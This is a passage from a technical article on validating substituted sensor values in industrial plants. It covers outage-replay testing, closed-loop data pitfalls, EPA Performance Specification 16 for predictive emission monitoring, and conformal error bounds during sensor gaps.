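The last row of the table shows that without its safety gates, ROAM cut the GRU's error on hidden changes to 5.3, but it overcorrected on visible changes and made that error slightly worse than with no correction. The gates hold back corrections when conditions are unfamiliar, which is also when the original model is most wrong. In these tests the gates appear to have done more harm than good, because they gave up a large improvement on hidden changes to avoid a slight increase in error on visible ones. However,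 they are meant to guard against confidently wrong corrections, and a test with few misleading records gives them little chance to do that.

The researchers also report that ROAM works less well when several things change sharply at once, and that it assumes conditions stay much the same within an interval. In the penicillin test, it closed only part of the gap after a severe fault in the air supply. They describe the gates as risk control based on experiments, with no guarantee that every correction improves the estimate.

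ROAM also needs written records, and these contain only what somebody noticed. A log may record that the plant switched to a new ore, and a language model can reasonably infer from this that the slurry has changed. The log is unlikely to record that a pressure gauge's reading has crept upwards unnoticed for three months. ROAM then has to rely on the process signals and the late measurements, and if the plant has no late measurements, the drift can continue until someone takes a sample.

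## Testing against historical data and against a reference instrument

Most accuracy figures for substituted values come from tests in which engineers take historian data from a period when the sensor was working, hide some of the readings, have the model fill them in, and average the errors. These tests need no new equipment. But the results apply only to readings like the hidden ones, and a real outage usually removes very different readings.

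### Hidden readings and real outages

Many researchers hide readings at random to test a method. Suppose the thermometer in the 60 °C tank records a value every minute, and an engineer puts a random fifth of the readings in the test set and trains on the rest. For 96% of the test readings, the training set contains a reading from one minute before or after. A method that copies this neighbour will look very accurate. If readings a minute apart have a correlation of 0.99, its typical error is about 0.14 of the signal's standard deviation. In the middle of an eight-hour outage, the nearest reading is four hours away, and copying it may be worse than always guessing the average.

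A model can benefit from these neighbours even if time is not one of its inputs. The steam pressure, flow and valve position also barely change in a minute, so a large network can memorise the training rows and return the temperature from the closest match, but next month's readings may not closely match any training row.

Hiding readings at random also produces gaps of the wrong length. If each reading has the same chance q of disappearing, the average gap is 1/(1 − q) readings long. At the Avedøre wastewater plant, roughly 40% of each signal was missing, mostly in long stretches. Deleting 40% of readings at random gives gaps that average 1.7 readings, or about three minutes at one reading every two minutes. Only one gap in 3,800 would last 20 minutes or more. A method that scores well on these short gaps could still be useless on the real record, even though both are missing the same percentage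 of readings.

Testing on the real outages would solve this, but the true values during them are usually unknown. STDiff therefore judges its curves for Avedøre only by eye. Sometimes a few true values exist because a technician took a laboratory sample or a manual reading during the outage. These are worth collecting, since they are the only direct evidence of how the model performs when the sensor is out.

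Past records also contain few process upsets, and sensor outages often coincide with them. If the readings hidden for testing are taken evenly from the record, too few will come from upsets, the conditions that matter most.

Engineers can try to make up for the shortage with simulated faults, but these have their own biases. *FactoryNet* (2026) is a dataset of about 57,000 runs of industrial machines, mostly robot arms, of which about 42,000 are simulated. Its developers generated 37,500 simulated runs with faults and discarded 6,072 of them, 5,138 of those because the fault left no measurable trace. They acknowledge that this biases the remaining faults towards ones that are easy to detect. They also found that an uncalibrated simulator gave no usable signal for detecting faults on either of the two real robots they tested. A model that handles simulated upsets well may therefore fail in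 a real one.

An average can hide rare large errors. A model that is always wrong by 0.5 °C has the same mean absolute error as one that is exactly right 99 times and wrong by 50 °C the hundredth time. Engineers can tell them apart without further tests by also reporting the largest error, the share of errors beyond a set limit, and how long those errors last.

### Records from a plant under control

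Most plant records come from periods when a controller was working, so a model trained on them can miss the effects of the controller's actions. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C through a cold night by heating more. The record shows the heating changing with the weather outside while the room temperature barely moves. Someone who knew nothing about heaters could conclude from this record that heating has no effect on temperature.

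Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller of this kind. In terms of the room, the heating O changes at a rate proportional to the difference between the target R and the temperature P, and the temperature is the sum of the heating and the outside disturbance D:

dO/dt = k(R − P)
P = O + D.

In a 1,000-second run with a constant target, the correlation between heating and temperature was 0.002, although heating directly affects temperature. Heating's correlation with the disturbance was −0.999, although the disturbance affects heating only through temperature. More data would not change these correlations, because the controller is meant to cancel the disturbance.

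If the controller usually keeps the water in the heated tank within 0.2 °C of 60 °C, a model meant to replace the thermometer could always output 60 °C and usually be wrong by no more than 0.2 °C. The error stays this small only while the thermometer works. Once the thermometer fails, the tank can drift several degrees from the estimate, as calculated earlier.

The other consequence is that the model may not learn what the valve does. Let x be the tank's temperature in degrees above 60 °C, and u the valve opening in percentage points above its usual position. With hourly steps, suppose the tank follows

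x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + 0.5·u(k) + w,

and the controller closes the valve by one point for every degree the tank is too hot, so u(k) = −x(k). Every row of the record then satisfies x(k+1) = 0.4·x(k) + w. The correct model, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, fits this record. So does a model with a = 0.4 and b = 0, in which the valve does nothing. Any pair of numbers with a − b = 0.4 gives the same predictions on every row, so no test on this record can tell the models apart, however long the record is.

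Suppose the thermometer fails and an operator opens the valve by 4 points and leaves it there. The correct model predicts that the tank will settle at 80 °C, and the other predicts that it will stay at 60 °C.

Real records are rarely this extreme, but the problem is well known in system identification, the fitting of models to a plant's behaviour. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains that fitting a model directly to such data can miss the true system even with unlimited data, because noise in the readings also affects the control action through the feedback loop. *Estimating Closed-Loop Multiple-Input Single-Output Dynamic Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2026) warns that a model may wrongly include part of a disturbance in its description of the process, but adds that there are well-established techniques for correcting this. According to *Estimation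 of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025), whether the data can determine a plant's parameters depends partly on what the engineers know about the controller and whether they can vary the inputs.

The most useful data contain variation that the controller did not cause. When Kennaway also let the target vary at random, the correlation between heating and temperature rose from 0.002 to 0.718. A model can therefore learn more about the valve from a few days in which operators moved the set point, or from a short trial in which engineers step the valve by hand, than from a year of steady operation. Engineers can also score the model separately on these periods, where it will do badly if it has learned the wrong effect for the valve.

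Plants do not always keep the data this requires. A data historian may store the valve's actual position but not the position the controller asked for, or the reverse. FactoryNet sorts every signal into four groups: what the controller commanded, the effort the machine used (such as motor current), what the sensors measured, and background conditions such as the load. It compares seven earlier public datasets, only two of which record both commands and effort in full.

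The developers also tested which signals help detect faults in a robot arm. They trained a small network on healthy runs to predict one group of signals from another, and treated a large prediction error as a sign of a fault. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

| Inputs | Predicted signal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded motion | Torque sensors | 94.8 |
| Commanded motion | Motor torque | 82.8 |
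| 18 signals chosen at random | Motor torque | 83.3 |
| All 124 other signals | Motor torque | 76.2 |
| Commanded motion | Measured position and speed | 61.3 |

The last row shows the thermostat problem in a robot. The arm's controller corrects most of the error in its position, so during a fault the position looks nearly normal and the fault shows up as extra torque. Using all the signals as inputs did worse than using 18, probably because the fault also changes many of those inputs, so the prediction shifts with the fault. Commanded signals had no special advantage as inputs in this test, since 18 randomly chosen signals did equally well at predicting motor torque. The choice of signal to predict mattered much more. The test used robots rather than process plants, and the task was to detect faults rather than replace a sensor, but the same effect should occur wherever a controller holds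 the measured quantity steady.

Some researchers try to choose a soft sensor's inputs by cause and effect. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors* that correlations can be spurious and may change with operating conditions, whereas causal relations tend to hold. They consider randomised experiments the most reliable way to find causes, but say they are seldom practical in a large plant. Most methods therefore look for causes in ordinary records.

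In *Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling*, Chen, Li and Zio (2026) use cross mapping to select a model's inputs. If the feed flow influences the product's quality, for example, the recent history of the quality signal should contain information about the feed flow. The method finds past moments when the quality followed a similar course and uses the feed flow at those moments to estimate the current feed flow. The more accurate the estimate, the stronger Chen and colleagues assume the influence to be. They repeat this for a range of time delays, and a second version removes influences that pass through a third signal. They keep the inputs whose influence exceeds a threshold, chosen from several values to give the lowest error on held-back data.

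On two industrial datasets, the basic version reduced the root-mean-square error by about 9% on average compared with the best existing method. The second version reduced the worst-case error by about 8% more. These modest gains do not show that the method found true causes, because a non-causal input can also lower the error on recorded data. Tight control would also weaken the method, since it removes most of the traces that a disturbance leaves in the controlled signal. Kennaway argues more broadly that any causal method that relies on causes showing up as correlations will fail on a plant under control.

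### Better tests on the same records

Engineers can make tests on past data much more realistic by changing which data they hold out from training. The simplest improvement is to train on earlier data and test on later data, as Fayaz and colleagues did for a cement kiln. This shows some of the effect of drift, new raw materials and changing seasons. Discarding the data between the two periods also helps, because it keeps the last training rows from resembling the first test rows. The discarded stretch should be longer than the time over which readings stay correlated.

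A supplier that sells one model to many sites should test it on whole plants left out of the training data. For a single plant, the equivalent is to leave out a whole operating regime, such as every period at high load or every period with a particular feedstock. The mining thickener test used a similar split, with only normal operation in the training data. A random split would have mixed periods of changed operation into the training data and probably hidden much of the models' error on them.

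Models must also be scored separately in each operating condition. Cao and colleagues suggest calculating the root-mean-square error in each condition, then reporting the mean and standard deviation of these errors. Suppose model A has errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 °C in four conditions, and model B has an error of 2 °C in all four. Both have a mean of 2 °C, but the standard deviation is 2 °C for A and zero for B. If the fourth condition covers only 2% of the record, pooling all the rows gives A an error of 1.2 °C and B an error of 2 °C. An engineer who looked only at the pooled errors would choose A, despite its 5 °C error in the rarest condition.

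Engineers can make the gaps realistic by replaying outages that the plant has already had. The plant's data historian shows when each outage began, how long it lasted and which other signals disappeared with it. Engineers can remove the same signals for the same length of time from a period when everything was working, then compare the model's values with the true ones. The test should hide all later readings from the model and keep any clock errors and logging delays. It should also include simple rules, such as holding the last value, as a comparison.

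A replay reproduces the length of the outage and the shared failures, but not the plant conditions that caused the outage. If an analyser cuts out only at high concentrations, every replay uses data from concentrations low enough for it to work. Engineers can reduce this bias by replaying outages in the most abnormal periods for which they have readings, though these may still be milder than the conditions during real outages. As in the Avedøre simulation, the recorded plant was responding to its real sensors, so a replay does not show how the plant would behave if a controller used the model's values.

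The strongest test that does not affect the plant is to run the model live beside a working sensor for weeks or months while the controllers keep using the sensor. This exposes problems that historical data can hide, such as late data, changed units or a model that needs future readings. Engineers can also compare each prediction with a sensor reading, but if they trained the model on the same sensor, they still need an occasional independent measurement.

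### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model passes every test. How often might it still fail? Let a trial be one replayed outage and a failure be an error above a limit that the engineers set in advance, such as 5 °C at any time during the outage. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

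p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a prediction completes n independent trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit is about 10% after 30 trials without a failure, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Safety standards can require failure rates far below 0.1%.

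The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but gaps in plant data seldom are. One faulty network switch may cause twenty outages in a month, and a worn probe may fail in the same way every time. When engineers create test gaps by hiding readings from the same week, those gaps share the same weather, feedstock and set points, so a model that fills one accurately will probably fill the others accurately too.

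Statisticians use a rough correction for this. If n trials fall into groups of m, and trials in the same group have a correlation r in whether they fail, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

independent trials. Suppose engineers hide 600 gaps, 100 in each of six production campaigns that use different raw materials, and the model passes them all. If the gaps were independent, the limit would be 0.5%. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 600 gaps are worth about 55, and the limit is about 5%. If the outcome depends entirely on the raw material, they are worth six trials and the limit is 39%. (The shortcut 3/n gives 50% here, because it is inaccurate for small n.) Hiding another thousand gaps in the same six campaigns would hardly help, but a seventh campaign would.

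Live trials have the same limit. If a plant has one upset a month, a year-long trial beside a working sensor would include about twelve. Even if the model handled all twelve, its failure rate during upsets could be as high as 22%.

### Predictive emission monitoring

Formal tests have existed for many years for one kind of substituted value, predicted exhaust emissions. Plants that burn fuel often have to monitor the pollutants in their exhaust, such as nitrogen oxides, usually with a gas analyser that samples the exhaust continuously. A predictive emission monitoring system calculates the pollutant from other readings, such as temperatures, pressures and fuel flow, so the plant can do without the analyser. Engineers have built such models for gas turbines since the 1970s.

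The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the tests in *Performance Specification 16* (2023). The rule took effect in April 2009, and eCFR's *Appendix B to Part 60* (2026), in the online edition of the federal regulations, still listed it in August 2026. It applies when a plant owner chooses to use a model, with any required approval, to show that the plant meets certain federal limits.

The owner must first define the operating envelope, the minimum and maximum of each input, and support it with development data, supplier information or engineering calculations. Without that support, the model may be used only within the ranges that occur during its certification test. The owner must also account for seasons and fuel type. A model needs at least three inputs unless the EPA approves an exception. This minimum makes some sense, because a model with one or two inputs has little to cross-check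 them against.

An envelope that checks each input separately can allow combinations that are absent from the past data. A turbine may have run at full load and also in very cold air, but never both at once. The problem grows quickly with the number of inputs. If past data filled a sphere that just fits inside the box of allowed values, the sphere would take up 52% of the box with three inputs and 0.25% with ten. Most of the approved envelope could then consist of combinations absent from the data.

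The specification also requires the plant to check every input at least once a day. The plant can compare duplicate sensors, cross-check the inputs with a second model, or compare readings with a known reference point. The owner needs approval before replacing a failed input with a calculated value, so the specification applies the same caution to substituted inputs as to the model itself. Daily checks suit emission reports, which people can correct later, but they are far too infrequent for most control loops.

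EPA's *Example Specifications and Test Procedures for Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems*, the guidance that came before Performance Specification 16, went further on faulty sensors. It called for hourly checks and a perturbation test. In the perturbation test, the tester shifted each sensor's reading to just short of the point where the system would declare it failed, and recorded how far the predicted emission moved. The prediction could move by no more than 20% of the emission standard. The tester then repeated this with failed sensors replaced by calculated values, and with several sensors failing together. The test directly measures the worst effect of a silent failure, a fault that the system does not detect. Performance Specification 16 lists a sensor alert test only as an option and sets no such limit on the effect of an undetected fault.

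### The accuracy test

The main test compares the model with a reference method, an approved way of measuring the gas directly. The owner must finish training the model before certification begins, so the training and test data cannot overlap as they do with random splits. The tests then take place at low, middle and high load. The table gives the requirements, and its accuracy limits apply to concentrations above 100 parts per million (ppm).

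| Check | How often | Comparison | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor evaluation | Daily | Every input | Must find faulty sensors |
| Certification, for reporting excess emissions | After installation | 9 runs, 3 at each load | 10% |
| Certification, for showing continual compliance | After installation | 27 runs, 9 at each load | 10% at each load, plus statistical tests |
| Relative accuracy audit | Each quarter without a yearly test | 3 runs of 30 minutes | 10% |
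| Relative accuracy test audit | Yearly | 9 runs at normal load | 10% |

The limit is 20% between 10 and 100 ppm, and 2 ppm for lower concentrations. Relative accuracy is

RA = (|d̄| + |cc|) / R̄, with cc = t·S/√n.

Here d̄ is the average difference between the model and the reference method, S is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of runs, R̄ is the average reference value, and t is a value from a statistical table (2.306 for nine runs). The term cc makes the test harder to pass when the differences vary a lot or there are few runs, which is an improvement on using the average error alone.

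A model can pass the relative accuracy test despite a large error in one run. Suppose the reference method gives 150 ppm in all nine runs at one load, and the model is 3 ppm too low in eight of them and 30 ppm too low in the ninth. The average difference is 6 ppm, the standard deviation is 9 ppm and the confidence coefficient (cc) is 6.9 ppm. The relative accuracy is therefore 8.6%, which meets the limit, although one run was wrong by 20%. The specification also has a bias test, which requires a correction when the average difference exceeds cc. Here the bad run raises cc above the average difference, so no correction is needed. The model can also pass a further test that compares the variance of its values with that of the reference values. An owner who does extra runs may discard up to three at each load, though the report must include them.

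Each run compares averages over at least 21 minutes when the tester takes continuous samples. A model that reads 30% high for half the run and 30% low for the other half would show almost no error. Averaging is reasonable for emission limits that apply to averages over time, but a controller would respond to both errors. Passing the test therefore gives little assurance about using the same value in a fast control loop.

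The rule's 10% limit was controversial because gas analysers used for the same purpose had a 20% limit. In *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009), the EPA replied that the 20% figure dated from the 1970s and that most of the predictive systems it had data on could meet 10% repeatedly. Those systems were already in use, so the data probably left out models that had failed earlier. The data show that a good system can meet the limit, but they are weak evidence of how often a new one will.

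The EPA kept the quarterly audits, which some commenters wanted removed, because it knew of no data showing that predictive systems stay accurate over long periods without checks. One commenter had argued that these systems are inherently reliable. A plant that passes every check for a year can replace the quarterly audits with one mid-year audit the next year, but returns to quarterly audits after a failure. The owner must certify the model again if it fails a check or the plant changes in a way that could significantly affect emissions, such as turbine ageing or a new operating mode. A model certified at 80–100% of the plant's range needs new tests before the plant can use it at 50–100%.

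A plant that runs continuously compares its model with a direct measurement for less than 0.1% of the year, because the three quarterly audits take 4.5 hours in total and the yearly test about 3 hours. The EPA rejected calls for a much longer comparison, like the one in its emissions trading rules, because the cost would make predictive systems impractical. Even if all 27 certification runs went well and were independent, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence limit of 11% on the share of similar periods with bad predictions. The runs are probably worth fewer than 27 independent trials, because they take place on the same few days at the same three loads.

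When an input leaves the envelope, the system must notify the operator, and the plant may not use the resulting emission values to show compliance. The plant can keep running with a gap in its emission record, but a controller that depends on the value must still act in the next cycle. To use the same approach for control, a plant would need a fallback ready whenever an input leaves the envelope.

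The EU's 2021 conclusions on best available techniques for large combustion plants allow predictive systems to replace continuous measurement of nitrogen oxides on existing open-cycle gas turbines, and on natural-gas turbines under 100 megawatts that run for fewer than 1,500 hours a year. The European standards body CEN published a technical specification for predictive systems, CEN/TS 17198, in 2018. For ordinary gas analysers, the standard EN 14181 requires at least 15 paired measurements with a reference method at calibration and at least five in each yearly check.

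### Learned models of emissions

Published studies of learned emission models often use weaker tests than the EPA does. Potts, Hackney and Leontidis (2023), in *Tabular Machine Learning Methods for Predicting Gas Turbine Emissions*, used test-bed data from several Siemens SGT-400 gas turbines. They compared XGBoost and SAINT, a Transformer for tabular data, with a physics-based model that Siemens Energy developed. For nitrogen oxides, XGBoost's average error was 0.62 and the physics-based model's was 4.46.

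The learned models were trained and tested on ten random splits of the rows, so rows from the same turbine could appear in both the training and test sets. Before that, 84% of the original 37,204 rows had been removed, including those with missing values, negative emission readings or liquid fuel. The physics-based model did not learn from the rows in these splits, so the comparison probably favours XGBoost. A test on a turbine absent from the training data would be fairer.

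Average errors can be misleading, as the carbon monoxide results show. XGBoost had an average error of 5 and a root-mean-square error of 118, which means that at least one error was larger than 2,700. The physics-based model's average error was about 2.5 million. If these figures are in parts per million, as in the paper's plots, that is more than the concentration of pure carbon monoxide, which is one million. A small number of runaway outputs caused this, and the researchers report that the median errors were not excessive. A limit on the output would have caught the worst of them, so the averages are a poor guide to which model is better in normal operation.

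The researchers also used a smaller dataset to which Siemens Energy had applied its own filters, leaving 9,873 of the original rows before further cleaning. XGBoost's root-mean-square error for carbon monoxide fell from 118 to 9 on this data, partly because the filters removed unusual inputs. Filtering is legitimate if the live system rejects the same inputs. Test results should then include both the accuracy figure and the share of operating time in which the system gives a value.

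A later study by the same group, *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (Potts, Hackney and colleagues, 2026), had direct emission measurements for only one turbine in a fleet of 57. The researchers give each prediction a trust score, but they acknowledge that they cannot measure the error on the other 56 turbines. Short tests with a portable analyser, like the EPA's quarterly audits, could supply some of the missing evidence. If engineers tested ten of the 56, chosen at random, and the model was accurate on all ten, they could be 95% confident that it was inaccurate on no more than about a quarter of the fleet.

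## Error bounds and time limits for predicted readings

Tests on past data give a model's typical error, but an operator reading an estimated temperature needs to know how far off that value could be. Many models therefore give an error bound with each estimate, such as 60 °C plus or minus 2 °C. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated bounds, so 90% bounds should contain about nine true values in ten. A plant most needs the bounds to achieve their stated coverage while a sensor is out, but it then has no readings to check them against.

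### How a model estimates its own error

Some models output quantiles, which are values the true reading should stay below a stated share of the time. To train a 90% quantile, engineers penalise an output that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so that about one reading in ten exceeds the output. A low and a high quantile together give a range, which the model learns from the same training data as its estimate. If a tank always stayed between 58 and 62 °C at a given valve position in that data, the model will give roughly that range even after a steam leak has cooled the tank by ten degrees.

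Engineers can also train several copies of a model from different random starting points and measure how much their estimates differ. Suppose five copies estimate 59, 60, 60, 60 and 61 °C, a variance of 0.4, and each puts the variance of the noise in the readings at 1. The total variance is 1.4, which gives a 95% range of about 60 ± 2.3 °C. The copies tend to disagree about states missing from their training data, so a wide spread is a useful warning. But they share that data and their inputs, so they can agree on a wrong value, like the two models of the water tank that relied on one inflow meter.

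Another approach is to measure how far the current inputs are from the training data, without using the estimate. The Mahalanobis distance measures this relative to the spread of the data and accounts for correlations between inputs. If steam pressure and flow always rise together, high pressure with low flow is far from the data, even though it would pass an operating envelope that checks each input separately. However, no distance measure can detect a change that doesn't affect the inputs, such as the hidden changes in the mining thickener.

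### Trust scores for a turbine fleet

Potts and colleagues combined these signals for their fleet of 57 gas turbines, only one of which had emission measurements. Their model is an ensemble of recurrent networks that read 64 time steps of a turbine's operating signals and predict the next value of nitrogen oxides. Each network also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained this confidence on the measured turbine to match exp(−e/5), where e is the size of the prediction error, so a perfect prediction should get 1 and an error of 5 units should get 0.37.

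They then trained an XGBoost model on held-back data from the same turbine to predict the size of the error from the Mahalanobis distance, the total uncertainty, the disagreement among the networks, and the confidence. The system converts the predicted error into a trust score from 0 to 100 and a level of high, medium or low. It also lists reasons for a reduced score, such as disagreement among the networks.

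On the measured turbine, more confident predictions were more accurate. The average error was 0.202 over all predictions, 0.117 for the most confident half and 0.070 for the most confident tenth. The table shows the results by trust level. Its last column is the average number of input signals outside the range of the measured turbine's training data.

| Trust level | Measured turbine: predictions | Measured turbine: average error | Other turbines: share of predictions | Other turbines: inputs out of range |
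|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,401 | 0.22 | 44.7% | 0.98 |
| Medium | 68 | 0.77 | 51.6% | 2.80 |
| Low | 4 | 1.11 | 3.7% | 2.57 |

More than half of the predictions on the other turbines were rated below high trust, compared with about 1% on the measured one, so the score responds to unfamiliar conditions. However, the errors for the medium and low levels come from only 72 predictions. XGBoost can also hardly predict an error larger than those it trained on, because it builds its output from those cases, so a turbine with errors ten times larger than any on the measured turbine would not get a correspondingly low score.

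The trust score can be checked on turbines without emission measurements, because the networks also predict the next values of the ordinary operating signals, which every turbine records. The trust score does not use the errors of those predictions. In the high-trust group, the error on these signals was 0.15 on the measured turbine and 0.66 on the others, so a "high" label probably means less on the other turbines. High-trust predictions on those turbines also had about one input out of range on average. Under the EPA's rules, one input outside the operating envelope is enough to exclude a value from a compliance calculation.

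Distance from the training data alone would have been a poor guide, since the low-trust predictions on the other turbines were slightly closer to it than the high-trust ones. Potts and colleagues describe the score as an estimate of reliability, not a measurement of accuracy. It could help engineers decide which turbines to visit with a portable analyser, but it does not give an error limit that a controller could use.

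### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a bound, and it works with any model. Suppose engineers have 99 past cases that they did not use for training, and they want 90% coverage. They calculate the size of the model's error in each case and take the 90th smallest as the bound. If that error is 1.8 °C and the model now estimates 60 °C, the range is 58.2 to 61.8 °C.

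Suppose the error bound is the 90th smallest of 99 past errors. A new prediction's error brings the total to 100. If the new case is the same kind of case as the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It is no larger than the bound for 90 of those ranks, so the bound covers the new error with 90% probability. A poor model gets a wide bound with the same coverage.

With n past errors and a permitted miss rate α, the error bound is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If k is larger than n, there is no finite bound. A 95% bound therefore needs at least 19 past errors (*Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities*, 2026), and a 99.9% bound needs at least 999.

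The argument assumes the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely. Plant data break this assumption even when every sensor works, because the plant drifts. According to *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026), the exact guarantee cannot hold for time series. *OmniST* (2026), which estimates readings at places with no sensor, adds that a bound fixed on earlier data covers too few of the later values.

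Gaps break the assumption more seriously because sensors tend to fail when the plant is abnormal. In the earlier example, the plant was abnormal in 1% of the recorded minutes but in 17% of the gap minutes. If the model's error exceeds the bound in every abnormal minute, a bound that covers 90% of the recorded minutes covers only 76% of the gap minutes.

Errors also change as a gap lengthens. *Report the Floor* (2026) put conformal bounds around the last value, held constant, in four hourly datasets. Coverage fell from 0.99 one hour ahead to 0.64 at the point in the daily cycle where the held value was most out of date.

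### Correcting the bound after each reading

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the need for exchangeable data by adjusting the bound after every case. Their update rule is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ·(α − err(t)).

Here α is the target miss rate, and α(t) is the miss rate the method currently uses to set the bound. The term err(t) is 1 if the latest true value fell outside its bound and 0 otherwise. The experiments used a step size γ of 0.005. With a 10% target, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which widens the next bound, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the bound. Nine hits offset one miss, so the method settles at about one miss in ten.

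The method kept its coverage near the target in tests on the volatility of all twelve stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed bound failed.

They also proved that, for any data, the miss rate after T steps is within 181/T of the target with these settings. Getting within one percentage point can therefore take 18,100 steps, or nearly 13 days of one-minute readings. Over an eight-hour outage, the guarantee only keeps the miss rate within 38 percentage points of the target. The guarantee also allows misses to cluster, so a method could cover every calm hour and miss an entire upset. The proof relies on the error bound becoming infinitely wide if misses continue, which is of little use to a controller. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up, removes the need to know in advance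 how fast the data will change.

The more basic problem is that calculating err(t) requires the true value, which a failed sensor no longer provides. α(t) can then only stay at its last value, so the bound stops adapting.

A software mistake could make this worse. If the historian stores the estimate in place of the sensor reading without marking it, the method compares the estimate with itself, finds no error, and counts a hit every minute. After eight hours, α(t) has risen from 0.10 to 0.34. The bound has narrowed throughout the outage and is now meant to cover only 66%, but the operators' screen still shows it as a 90% bound.

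Zinflou added adaptive bounds to the method for filling 91-day gaps in electricity records. These bounds covered 93–95% of the true values, close to the 95% target, while fixed bounds fell short of the target by up to 7.5 percentage points. However, the gaps were artificial, so the true load was available to update the adaptive bounds. A meter that is really out for 91 days would provide no readings for these updates.

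### Late and occasional measurements

Many plants get some true values during an outage, such as a daily laboratory sample. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studied the case in which each true value arrives τ steps late. The rule becomes α(t+τ) = α(t) + γ·(α − err(t)), which splits into τ sequences that are updated in turn. With a delay of five steps, the update at step 6 uses only the result from step 1. Each sequence is updated once every τ steps, so the long-run guarantee takes about τ times as long to reach the same accuracy.

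The ratio r = τ/L compares a delay τ with L, the time over which errors stay correlated. A laboratory result that arrives a day late is still useful for correcting errors from fouling that builds up over two months (r ≈ 1/60), but not from a feed change that lasts two hours (r = 12). In simulations, the ratio explained performance well when errors faded at a steady rate, and less well when the process switched between states, as a plant does when it changes operating mode.

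Late results can also make the correction overshoot. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) explains that the system makes several predictions before the effect of an update is visible, so the method may keep widening a bound that is already wide enough. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers the case where results may never arrive and the system can track only a limited number of pending predictions.

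*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) assumes that nobody ever checks a prediction that the system has used. At each step, its method either gives a prediction or, at random times, obtains the true value, much as a plant might send a worker to take a manual reading. Over T steps, it obtains the true value about T^(2/3) times. For hourly estimates over a year, that is about 425 readings, or slightly more than one a day. For estimates every minute, it is about 18 a day.

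With hourly estimates for a year and a choice of eleven bound widths, the formula gives a guaranteed coverage about 20 percentage points below the chosen setting, although coverage in the experiments could be higher than the guarantee.

The proof also requires the true values not to depend on the predictions. This assumption is reasonable for a display that nobody acts on, but a controller that uses the estimate changes the plant and therefore later true values. The random timing also matters because, if workers take readings only when the plant is calm, the method will learn bounds for calm conditions.

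Similar equipment may also help set the error bound. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) calibrates the bound for one unit on other units that still have readings. If one of a plant's six identical tanks lost its sensor, the plant could use the other five, but their prediction errors would not reflect a fault specific to the sixth.

### Separate bounds for short and long gaps

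Huang and Chang (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, tested whether conformal bounds stay reliable as an outage lengthens. They ran a small recurrent network on public traffic and air-quality records, with a 90% coverage target for the bounds. For each forecast, they counted how many consecutive readings the sensor had missed, and called more than 12 a long gap. The two air-quality records in the table share some stations.

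| Record | Coverage, all forecasts | Coverage, long gaps |
|---|---|---|
| METR-LA (traffic) | 0.893 | 0.864 |
| AQI-36 (air quality) | 0.918 | 0.575 |
| AQI-437 (air quality) | 0.919 | 0.793 |

On AQI-36, the bounds seem slightly too wide overall, but in long gaps more than 40% of the true values fell outside them.

These figures cover only forecasts that Huang and Chang could check. In the traffic record, only 7.6% of the long-gap forecasts had a true reading to compare with. Coverage for the rest is unknown, so coverage over all the long-gap forecasts could be anywhere from 7% to 99%. They also ran a stricter test that allows for readings that depend on one another. Of its 30 results, 26 were inconclusive and four had no readings to check, so the test could neither confirm the target coverage nor establish a shortfall.

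One remedy is to calculate a separate bound for each range of gap lengths, using only past errors from gaps in that range. Each group then needs enough errors. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), which groups cases by which inputs are missing, recommends about 100 per group for a stable bound. A model with ten inputs has 1,023 such groups, so it would need more than 100,000 cases. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) aims for a weaker guarantee, that coverage holds whenever a particular input is missing, whatever else is missing with it. This reduces the number of conditions from 1,023 to ten.

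For each number of hours ahead, *Report the Floor* also chooses whether to repeat the last value or copy the value from one season earlier. This brought coverage back to between 0.85 and 0.99.

Grouping by gap length, like replaying outages, does not reproduce the conditions that caused the gap. *Conformal Inference For Missing Data under Multiple Robust Learning* (2025) gives more weight to past errors from cases that resemble the missing ones, but it assumes that the chance of a gap depends only on recorded values. This may not hold for an analyser that cuts out at high concentrations.

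These bounds also cover only one moment at a time. An eight-hour outage has 480 one-minute estimates, and a 90% chance that all of them stay within their bounds is much harder to achieve than a 90% chance for each. The standard correction divides the permitted miss rate by 480, which requires at least 4,799 past errors. Engineers could instead replay 99 eight-hour outages, record the largest error in each, and use the 90th smallest of those errors as the bound. That bound has a 90% chance of holding throughout the next outage, if that outage is like the replayed ones.

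### From an error bound to a time limit

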